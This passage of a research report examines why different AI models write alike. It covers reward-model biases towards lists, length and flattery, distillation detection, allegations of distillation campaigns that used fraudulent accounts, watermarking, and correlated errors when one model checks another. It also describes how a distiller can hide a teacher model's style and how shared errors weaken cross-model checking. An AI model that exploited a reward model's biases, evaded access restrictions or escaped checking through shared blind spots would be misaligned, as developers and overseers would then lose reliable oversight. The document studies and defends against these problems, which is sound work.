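Real training is more complicated. Participants in the rating experiment compared abstracts that differed in many words at once, the reward for a word depends on its context, and developers often stop training before the model reaches the ideal solution. The values of β in the table are not extreme, though. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, used 0.1 for DPO and began at 0.01 for reinforcement learning. But the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, so values from one project don't transfer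 directly to another.

Xiao and colleagues stress that this amplification doesn't require bad data. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and the reward model captures this perfectly, training without a penalty still produces a model that always gives that answer. The tuned model reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often.

The starting model also matters because tuning multiplies its existing odds. Under the formula, an answer with zero probability stays at zero however much raters would have liked it. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B, the starting model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety reduced the mismatch between the tuned model's preferences and the reward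 model's from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match.

### What reward models learn

The formula assumes that the reward model has learned raters' preferences accurately, but reward models can pick up a much stronger preference than the data justifies. Zhang and colleagues built a collection of 71,600 pairs of answers without lists, and a reward model trained on it preferred lists 51% of the time in pairs that differed only in layout. They then added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list.

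| Added pairs, as a share of the original data | Preference for lists |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.7% | 77.5% |
| 1.4% | 79.5% |

The 0.7% is only about 500 pairs. Each percentage comes from 200 test pairs and could be off by about seven points, so the rise from 51% is clear but the differences among the last three rows are not. When Zhang and colleagues tuned models with biased reward models, the tuned models used more bold type and lists. The effect was stronger when the model kept generating new answers for the reward model to score during training than when it learned from one fixed set.

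*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more structured or heavier in jargon while keeping the content, and people and reward models chose between the versions. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. On structure, they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases, so they had learned a preference that people share. On jargon, they disagreed in more than half of cases.

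The training data contained milder versions of these biases. Annotators picked an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without 54.4% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the list preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64, nearly seven times the gap for the favoured words in Juzek and Ward's experiment. Tuning should therefore affect layout much more than vocabulary, although answers with lists may also have been better in other ways.

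All four of Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models learned from the same public dataset, Skywork, although two started from Google's Gemma 2 and two from Meta's Llama 3. They are therefore weak evidence that reward models in general have these biases, but they show how a shared dataset can give models from different companies similar preferences.

Other biases vary more between reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists biases towards extra paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on short and long versions of correct answers to maths problems, averaging 171 and 477 words. An older reward model favoured the long versions, while several newer ones penalised them. The newer models' developers had trained them on data selected to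 remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. Length bias may therefore push successive generations of chat models in opposite directions, first towards long answers and then towards short ones.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured how probable the text was under one language model and subtracted the median for the other models in a panel of ten. A high score means the text is especially characteristic of that model. The correlation between this score and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative.

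A developer who uses such a reward model could unintentionally tune a product towards another company's style. But the correlations are modest and may partly reflect content, since a model's most typical answers could also be better or worse than average.

### A preference for the familiar

Different models could also converge if raters like familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by a different team (Zhang et al.) that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias.

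The tuning formula shows how it reduces variety. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. For answers of equal quality, the tuned model's probabilities are then proportional to:

π₀^(1 + α/β)

If α and β are equal, tuning squares the original probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 60% of its metaphors, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 10%. After tuning, the shares are 78%, 20% and 2%. With a larger α or a smaller β, nearly every metaphor would use the river.

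If two base models favour similar answers because they learned from similar text, raters who prefer the familiar will push both towards the same answer, even if the developers use different raters. The same preference will push the models apart if they start with different favourites. This fits the findings on characters' names, where each model has a strong favourite but the favourite often differs between models.

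Typicality bias doesn't always make a model's answers too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports that, for some combinations of model and dataset, answers are more varied than the texts the model is supposed to match.

Raters' tastes differ more than a single reward score reflects. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Raters often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on items where raters disagreed.

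A reward model gives each answer one score regardless of who reads it, so it learns something close to the average taste of its raters. Two pools of very different raters could produce the same style if their average preferences match. A diverse pool doesn't guarantee a model that writes in diverse styles, because tuning amplifies the average preference and minority tastes largely disappear.

### Which training stage matters

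If shared preferences cause models to write alike, the resemblance should grow during preference tuning. Qiu and colleagues tested this by comparing OLMo 3 with Tülu 3 at each stage after pretraining. The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO, then to 0.164 after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Sentence matching and the measures of shared wording also showed the models becoming more alike.

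The form of the answers didn't follow the same pattern. The two models increasingly differed in their use of headings and of stock opening or closing phrases. Their use of lists became more similar, while the gap in vocabulary variety grew during DPO and then shrank.

Preference tuning therefore made the answers more similar in content but had mixed effects on style. The drop in embedding distance is thus weaker evidence for the influence of shared raters than it first appears. Part of the drop may also come from each model repeating itself more after DPO.

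Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured repetition within models directly. The OLMo 3 project released several versions of one 7-billion-parameter base model, each trained differently after pretraining. The Think version learned from reasoning written by two teacher models, and the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured the average embedding distance between the answers.

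| Version | Change during SFT | Change during DPO | Change during reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. DPO removed nearly six times as much diversity from Instruct as from Think, probably because Think had little left by then. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model and restored some of the lost variety. But it shows that the amount of diversity lost at each stage depends on the data and on the stages before it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, the opposite of the Think result.

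A model's outputs can become more similar in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. On creative-writing prompts, the Think version's embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An AI judge also rated its stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. These results cover one model at a time, so they can't show whether different models became more alike.

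Specific training texts can also create a habit, regardless of what raters prefer. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouse stories about Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used to tune one open model.

Mahapatra (2026) argues in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that tuning is not responsible for the characteristic style. The study compares how often 24 features, such as headings, bullet points and "delve into", appear in the output of 17 models and in human text. Four of the models have both a base and a tuned version.

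| Model | Base version, average multiple of human frequency | Tuned version, average multiple of human frequency | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but this is poor evidence that tuning has no effect. The average multiple rose in three of the four pairs. A few extreme features dominate the averages, such as headings in the tuned OLMo, which were about 2,100 times as frequent as in human text. The multiples vary so much between features that even a thirteenfold increase isn't significant. The human texts were general training documents rather than answers to the same prompts, so the multiples also reflect the demands of the task, not just the models' habits. Reinhart and colleagues,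 who had base and tuned models continue the same passages, found clear differences in grammar.

One of Mahapatra's results suggests that a habit can exist before tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of "delve into", 178 times the human rate. Chatbot text in its pretraining data could explain this, as could the expository topics in the prompts.

### Do developers share raters?

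The best-documented link between developers is shared preference data. Many of the top open reward models use Skywork's preference collection, and Zhang and colleagues describe another public collection of 700,000 pairs that combines at least eight earlier datasets. A developer who uses such a collection adopts its raters' tastes without hiring its own raters. These examples come from open projects, so they don't show how much preference data the largest commercial developers have in common.

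Using the same rating firms would link developers more directly. Juzek and Ward report that technology companies often recruit raters in the Global South and that many of these raters are young, but that little public information about them exists because major developers conceal the details of their procedures. Raters from the same region don't necessarily work for the same firm, follow the same instructions or like the same prose. These studies therefore make overlapping rater pools plausible but don't establish which firms serve several developers.

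Some commentators have suggested that words such as "delve" come from the varieties of English that raters speak, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward (2024) checked this against the International Corpus of English and found no variety in which the words were especially common. The check was weak for the rarest words, because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. "Delves" occurred about once in five million words of biomedical abstracts in 2020, and at that rate most of the national samples wouldn't contain it.

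None of the experiments described here varied the rater pool while keeping everything else the same. Juzek and Ward found no clear preference for the overused words among participants in India in one study, and a slight preference among mostly African participants in another. But the two studies used different abstracts, words and models, so the results don't show that where participants lived caused the difference. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, dialect or the task itself explains the preference. Raters who don't have time to judge the content may treat certain words as a sign of quality, and that could happen in any country.

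### Written guidelines and AI raters

Developers could also get similar results from different raters by giving them similar instructions. If two companies ask for thorough, well-organised answers, raters in Nairobi and Manila may both reward headings, even if they would never choose headings themselves.

Data from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the form of the rater's instructions matters. GPT-4 was the rater in two of the datasets they examined. It gave an overall preference in AlpacaEval, but in UltraFeedback it scored each answer for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and how well it followed the request.

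| Dataset | Rater | Average length of preferred answers (words) | Average length of rejected answers (words) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | Users | 192 | 160 | +20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4, overall preference | 325 | 239 | +36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, separate scores | 198 | 175 | +13% |

The length gap between preferred answers and the others was much smaller when GPT-4 had to give separate scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging specific qualities draws attention away from formatting. The requests and the answers also differed between the datasets, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

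AI raters make shared preferences more likely because many projects can use the same rater. For example, OLMo 3's Instruct version learned partly from pairs of responses that a GPT model had judged, so human raters can't be the only source of any effect DPO had on its style.

AI raters can also have much stronger preferences than people. When two answers differed only in formatting, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the one with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with emojis 86.75% of the time. Human preferences in the LMSYS-Arena data were generally weaker, and people did not favor emojis. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, AI judges chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A stronger preference means a larger reward gap, so a shared AI rater could make a habit nearly universal at values of β where human preferences would have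 a moderate effect.

Leaderboards give developers another common target. AlpacaEval ranks models by GPT-4's judgements, and Zhang and colleagues found that its top-ranking models used a lot of bold type and lists. When they ranked eight models with a reward model trained to ignore both, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places to first and Llama 3 70B fell three places to fifth. Developers who want a high rank have a reason to adopt the preferred format even if they never use GPT-4 as a rater in training.

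The evidence that shared datasets and AI raters explain similar layout is currently stronger than the evidence for shared human raters, since several projects document using them and experiments show that they affect formatting. For individual words, the only direct evidence is of a small preference among people. These causes can also combine, because companies may base guidelines on what users liked, and AI raters' preferences may come from human judgements.

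An experiment could separate the effect of the raters from the effect of their guidelines. Researchers would take one base model and one set of answer pairs, and have each of two pools of raters judge the pairs under each of two sets of guidelines. They would then tune a copy of the model on each of the four sets of judgements, and repeat each tuning run to measure how much copies differ by chance. If copies tuned on different pools' judgements under the same guidelines differed no more than repeats did, shared rating firms would be an unlikely cause of a common style. An AI rater could serve as a third pool.

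## What style reveals about shared training data

Sharing raters during preference tuning can make different companies' models write more alike, and so can sharing text at any stage of training. Two models that write alike may have learned from the same human authors or from chatbot prose on the web, or one may have learned from the other's output. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by tracing a model's habits to their source.

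### Three routes to the same style

If models write alike because they learned from the same human writers on the web, the resemblance should exist before any tuning and extend to every model trained on similar sources. It should also appear in base models from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the web still held little chatbot text.

If chatbot text on the web is making models write alike, newer base models should write more like the chatbots that were popular when their training pages appeared, and the resemblance should grow as newer pages enter the training data. A model can pick up the style of another company's chatbot this way even if its developer never used that chatbot.

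Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers, should move the student's style mainly towards that teacher's. The change should appear when versions of the student from before and after distillation are compared.

These invented distances show how the patterns would differ for a model X and two models from other companies, A and B.

| Version of X | Distance from A | Distance from B |
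|---|---|---|
| Older version | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Newer version, after learning from web pages with more chatbot text | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Newer version, after distillation from A | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The newer versions are equally far from A, so a single similarity score between X and A can't distinguish the two causes. The score is also the same in both directions. It would be just as high if A had learned from X, or if both had learned from another model.

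To look for related models, Sun and colleagues added Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, to their five chat models. They left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five, and recorded which of the five it matched with the missing model's answers. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It attributed most of Phi-4's answers to ChatGPT or DeepSeek, which could mean that Phi-4 was trained on output from similar models. But it also attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4, so the matches don't show which model was trained on another's output. The classifier also had to choose one of the five, so even the nearest model may not be close.

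### What students inherit from synthetic text

Controlled experiments avoid this uncertainty because researchers know what each model learned from. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT-generated dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would score 50%.

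If each model's answers follow a bell curve, 96.5% accuracy in telling the two models apart corresponds to a distance of 3.6 standard deviations, and 59.8% to 0.5. Training on one shared dataset would then have removed about 86% of the distance between the Meta and Google models, though neither had learned from the other. A public collection of ChatGPT dialogues can therefore make competing products write more alike even if their developers have no other connection.

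Training on different synthetic data had the opposite effect, making copies of the same model write differently. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the base Qwen2.5 7B on answers from the tuned Llama and another on answers from the tuned Gemma. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the tuned Llama and Gemma themselves.

They conclude that each copy kept its teacher's characteristics, but the 98.9% shows only that the two copies wrote differently. A more direct test would be to train the classifier on the teachers' answers and apply it to the copies' answers.

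### Tracing teachers through parts of speech

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) carried out that more direct test. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on text from each of five teacher models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The students learned to summarise documents, answer questions with written reasoning, or follow general instructions.

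Two simple methods failed to identify which teacher a student had learned from. The first used the probability that a teacher assigned to a student's text, but Gemma assigned unusually low probabilities to some of its own student's summaries. The second measured the similarity between students' and teachers' texts. For a student of Llama 3 8B that summarised news, comparing word counts identified the right teacher, but BERTScore, which compares embeddings, gave Llama 3 70B a slightly higher score. A classifier that used only similarity scores did about as well as guessing.

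Wadhwa and colleagues then looked at sequences of four parts of speech. "A sharp rise in" and "the final episode of" have no words in common, but both consist of a determiner, an adjective, a noun and a preposition. The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier to identify each teacher from the 50 most common sequences in the teachers' writing, and then applied it to the students' writing. Random guessing among the five teachers would be right 20% of the time.

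| Student's task | Accuracy with word sequences | Accuracy with parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news | 58% | 60% |
| Summaries of medical papers | 68% | 71% |
| Summaries of film reviews | 44% | 54% |
| Common-sense questions | 56% | 69% |
| Science questions | 48% | 51% |
| Questions about how quantities are related | 50% | 59% |
| General instructions | 56% | 55% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different percentages for three of these tasks, but the better method is the same in each case. Parts of speech probably help because a student can reuse a sentence pattern on a new subject but has to change many of the words.

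Accuracy of 51 to 71% is enough to show that students inherit grammar from their teachers, but it is too low to justify accusing a company of distillation. Two of the teachers are Llama models and two come from Mistral, so some of the errors may come from confusing related models. The method also assumes that the real teacher is among the candidates, and it doesn't account for how the student wrote before it was trained on the teacher's text.

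### Comparing a student with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do account for the student's earlier habits. They compare the student with an older checkpoint, a saved version of the model or a close relative from before the suspected distillation. Their method has four steps:

1. Send the same questions to all candidate teachers and collect their answers.
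2. Measure how well the student predicts each answer. The measure is the loss, ℓ, which is the average of −ln *p* over the answer's tokens, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means a better prediction.
3. Measure the older checkpoint's loss on the same answers.
4. Subtract the student's loss from the older checkpoint's, and average the result for each candidate.

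The score for an answer *y* is therefore:

score(*y*) = ℓ(older checkpoint, *y*) − ℓ(student, *y*)

The candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher. The following losses are invented.

| Candidate teacher | Loss of older checkpoint | Loss of student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The student predicts A's answers best, but so did the older checkpoint, perhaps because A writes short, formulaic solutions. The largest improvement is for B, where a score of 0.30 means the student gives B's tokens about 35% more probability than the older checkpoint did, as a geometric average.

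Subtracting one loss from the other works because it removes what both versions have in common. Some text is easy for any language model to predict, which lowers both losses. Pretraining on human and chatbot text from the web also lowers both, as long as the two versions had the same pretraining. The remaining difference comes from the training in between. If that training simply made the student better at maths, it should predict every candidate's solutions better, with little effect on how the candidates rank.

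If the newer version was pretrained on new data, the subtraction doesn't remove the influence of chatbot text on the web. A resemblance picked up from recent web pages could then look like distillation.

### Results with known teachers

In controlled experiments, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models by Meta, Google and Alibaba, each time on about 1,000 maths answers from one of three teacher models. Using two collections of questions gave them 24 students, and they kept the 19 whose maths had improved. They tested each student on questions from the collection it hadn't been trained on. They also included Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students, as a fourth candidate teacher.

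| Method | Students of Llama 3.3 70B | Students of Qwen3 8B | Students of GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Student's loss alone | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Student's loss, adjusted for how far the text can be compressed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Embedding similarity | 100% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Embedding similarity, relative to the older checkpoint | 50% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Loss relative to the older checkpoint | 100% | 100% | 100% |

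The 100% for direct embedding comparison is misleading, because a method that named Llama for every student would score 100%, 0% and 0%. The method that adjusts for compression has exactly those scores, and direct embedding comparison differs from them by only one student. Subtracting the older checkpoint improved the embedding method for Qwen's students but not for GPT-OSS's, so both the subtraction and the token probabilities matter.

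The teacher's influence appeared quickly. Rawat and colleagues repeated the test while training a Qwen2.5 1.5B student, and 32 answers were enough to identify each of the three teachers. Their method also identified all 19 teachers when the test questions were about programming instead of maths.

Identifying the teacher was less reliable when the distiller had given it unusual instructions. Rawat and colleagues had Llama write solutions in a format that suppresses its normal style, and then identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. The number rose to three when they showed each candidate some of the student's answers as examples to follow. Conspicuous habits are therefore unreliable evidence by themselves. Llama 3.3 70B normally numbers its steps with headings in every maths answer, but a developer who wants to hide the teacher can request another layout.

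### Access and assumptions

The method requires the probabilities that the student and the older checkpoint assign to a text someone else wrote. Anyone can get these from open-weight models, but commercial chat services generally don't provide them. Rawat and colleagues say the method needs only black-box access, which is true of the teachers, since they only have to answer questions.

The choice of older checkpoint also matters. For students based on the tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, tuned Llama models worked as the older checkpoint. Base Llama models worked when the teacher was Llama 3.3 70B, but never when it was GPT-OSS, probably because the difference between the student and a base model also includes the effects of Meta's own tuning.

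The method also needs the teacher's reasoning, the working that some models write before they answer. Rawat and colleagues tested seven publicly available models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and picked R1 as the teacher from ten candidates every time. When they used only R1's final answers, they never picked it. On one set of questions, removing the reasoning cut R1's average response from 5,086 words to 284. The developers of many commercial models hide the reasoning or show only a summary, which makes those models hard to identify as teachers.

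Rawat and colleagues assume that each student model learned from at most one teacher, through a final round of supervised fine-tuning on that teacher's answers. A commercial model may learn from several teachers at different stages. If one model writes the training text and another paraphrases it, the method might point to either of them or to neither.

Naming the most likely teacher is easier than showing that distillation took place at all, because some candidate always has the highest score. To decide whether there was a teacher, Rawat and colleagues measure the gap between the two highest scores. They ran 76 tests on the 19 controlled students and removed the real teacher from the candidates in half of the tests.

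| How they set the threshold | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Using all the controlled students | 85.5% |
| Using students of the other base models | 82.9% |
| Using students of the other teachers | 60.5% |

For a teacher that wasn't used to set the threshold, the decisions were only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The gap between the top two candidates was much smaller for students of Llama, which doesn't write long reasoning. A stricter statistical test detected all 12 students of Qwen and GPT-OSS but only one of Llama's seven.

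### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also examined models whose developers haven't disclosed a teacher. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

The most convincing case is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Alibaba released a preview version in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and QwQ-32B followed in March. Compared with the preview, QwQ-32B had improved most at predicting R1's answers, by a clear margin over the next candidate. Its training data may therefore have included R1's answers. They could also have entered the data indirectly, since R1's text was public by then.

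For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the highest-ranking candidates included OpenAI's o1 and the preview version of QwQ. The older checkpoint was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an earlier and much smaller base model, so the scores also reflect everything else that DeepSeek changed in its data and methods between the two models. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for QwQ.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models had no suitable older checkpoint, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL from 2019 instead. R1 and QwQ's preview came out before GPT-OSS, but that doesn't mean OpenAI copied Chinese models, since all of them may have inherited habits from o1. Because o1's reasoning is hidden, it scores low as a candidate source.

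In a separate test, Rawat and colleagues looked for the influence of o1 and its successor o3, which use unusually many characters not found on a basic English keyboard, such as "•". They replaced these characters with codes and measured how much worse the suspected student's predictions became, relative to the older checkpoint. The increase in loss was 0.06 to 0.07 for four students they had trained on o1's answers, and close to zero for most models with no known link to o1. It was 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.83 for GPT-OSS 120B.

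When Rawat and colleagues replaced GPT-2 XL with GPT-OSS 20B as the comparison model, the value for GPT-OSS 120B fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Much of that value therefore depends on the comparison model, so the large values for R1 and GPT-OSS don't mean that they learned more from o1 than the known students did.

### Allegations of distillation

Developers have made much stronger claims about distillation than these tests support, based mainly on records of who used their models. The public dispute dates back to at least January 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, raised the issue, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' output, Just Security reports.

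The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. As evidence, Anthropic cited IP addresses, details of the requests, the infrastructure behind them, and observations by other companies. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

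Later allegations involve more exchanges and more companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). The agencies allege that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1 and V3.

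OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in July 2026, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, offered no hard evidence.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Alibaba hadn't responded to the newspaper's request for comment on an earlier accusation by Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article also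 quotes a Chinese industry expert who sees the accusation as an attempt to hold back competitors. Fudan University (2026) also describes distillation as widely accepted in the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate, so part of the disagreement is about permission and access.

### Account logs and evidence in the text

Account logs can show that a company's employees collected millions of answers, but not whether the company used those answers to train a particular released model. Researchers can compare text to show that a model resembles a possible teacher, though the text alone doesn't establish how the resemblance arose. If the models are open, outsiders can check the textual evidence themselves, but they have to trust the developer's account of its logs.

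Logs can also miss some distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that buying other people's conversations with a chatbot is hard to stop. The buyer would get the teacher model's text without sending the model any requests.

Desai and colleagues' detecting models usually misidentified Moonshot's Kimi K3 as Claude, which fits Anthropic's allegation. But they misidentified Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models as GPT, although Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting answers from Claude. This doesn't refute the accusation, because Alibaba could have used GPT text as well, or used Claude's answers to train a different model.

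The answers could also have affected skills more than style. Anthropic reports that the companies it accused in February mainly sought Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. A model trained on such answers could learn to fix code without learning to write paragraphs like Claude. In some of the requests Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, Claude had to grade answers against a rubric, in effect serving as a reward model. DeepSeek's model could have learned Claude's preferences from those grades, as in other cases of tuning with AI raters, without learning from any of Claude's prose.

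A developer can make textual evidence stronger by planting a statistical mark in its model's answers. In one established scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a "green list" of possible next tokens, and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student that learns from the answers inherits a weaker form of the same bias. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, and the student picks green tokens at a rate *g* in *n* separate contexts, the probability of a rate that high without any link to the key is at most:

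exp(−2*n*(*g* − γ)²)

With γ at 50% and *g* at 52%, 1,000 contexts give 0.45, which is no evidence, while 10,000 contexts give 0.0003. The developer can estimate *g* from the student's ordinary output, so it doesn't need the student's probabilities.

Stronger marks are easier to detect but make the teacher's answers worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) eases this trade-off by favouring the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn. At the same accuracy on maths problems, the expected probability of a false alarm fell from 0.09 to 0.01. Such a mark identifies the source of the text but not how it reached the model, because marked answers that people post on the web could also end up in pretraining data.

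### Entangled lineages

Distillation and public synthetic data make it hard to say which models are related. DeepSeek published six models trained on R1's answers, some built on Alibaba's Qwen and others on Meta's Llama. The largest combines Meta's pretraining with DeepSeek's reasoning, so grouping it with only one company's models would be misleading. X-Coder, a programming model built on Qwen3 8B, was trained on several reasoning models' answers to questions generated by OpenAI's o3-mini.

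If both of Rawat and colleagues' tentative findings about QwQ are right, writing habits passed from Alibaba's preview model to DeepSeek-R1 and then back to Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

Training on text from other companies' models weakens the assumption that companies train their models independently. If ten developers' models have learned from each other's text, one developer's accidental choice could explain a habit that all ten share. The models would still write alike, but it would be harder to infer the cause from their similarity.

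A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence is lost. If shared data gives *n* models an average correlation of ρ on some habit, they provide about as much evidence as this number of independent models:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.1 between them count as about five independent models. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as fewer than two. Researchers rarely know the correlation, because developers don't disclose their data. Leaving out pairs of models from the same company is a sensible precaution in any study of convergence, but it doesn't remove links between companies.

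Even researchers who study distillation have trouble finding unrelated models. Rawat and colleagues wanted each student and teacher to come from different American companies, reasoning that legal constraints limit distillation between them. Only three of their 19 controlled pairs did. Another 14 include a Qwen model, and the researchers acknowledge that earlier distillation is harder to rule out in those pairs. Legal constraints also don't keep chatbot text out of web data. In the test for o1's unusual characters, Google's Gemma 3 12B was meant to be one of the models unrelated to o1, but its loss rose more than half as much as the known students' did. This could be a false alarm or a sign that Google's data contained text from o1, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

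## Whether models that write alike also fail alike

A model trained on another model's text can pick up its mistakes as well as its phrases. Two models can also repeat the same error because both were trained on the same web page. Shared mistakes matter when people use one model to check another, because the check only helps if the two models get different things wrong. If similar writing were a sign of similar mistakes, people could choose a second model that writes differently from the first. Researchers have measured shared mistakes in detail, but rarely together with style.

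### How correlation raises joint error

Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for errors that are not independent. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

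P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table shows other cases in which the first model's error rate is 10%.

| Second model's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 5.6% |

The two models in the last row share slightly more errors than those in the second row, even though their errors are less correlated, because the second model makes twice as many.

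Gorbett and colleagues found a similar trade-off when 15 open-weight models from five families judged whether claims were true. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Yet both models accepted a false claim almost as often in cross-family pairs (8.9%) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With a second type of classifier, cross-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Errors were therefore less correlated when the checking model came from another family, but this gave little extra protection against accepting false claims.

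### How often wrong answers match

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they may choose different answers, and the disagreement at least warns the user. It is more serious when they choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on two public leaderboards of such questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
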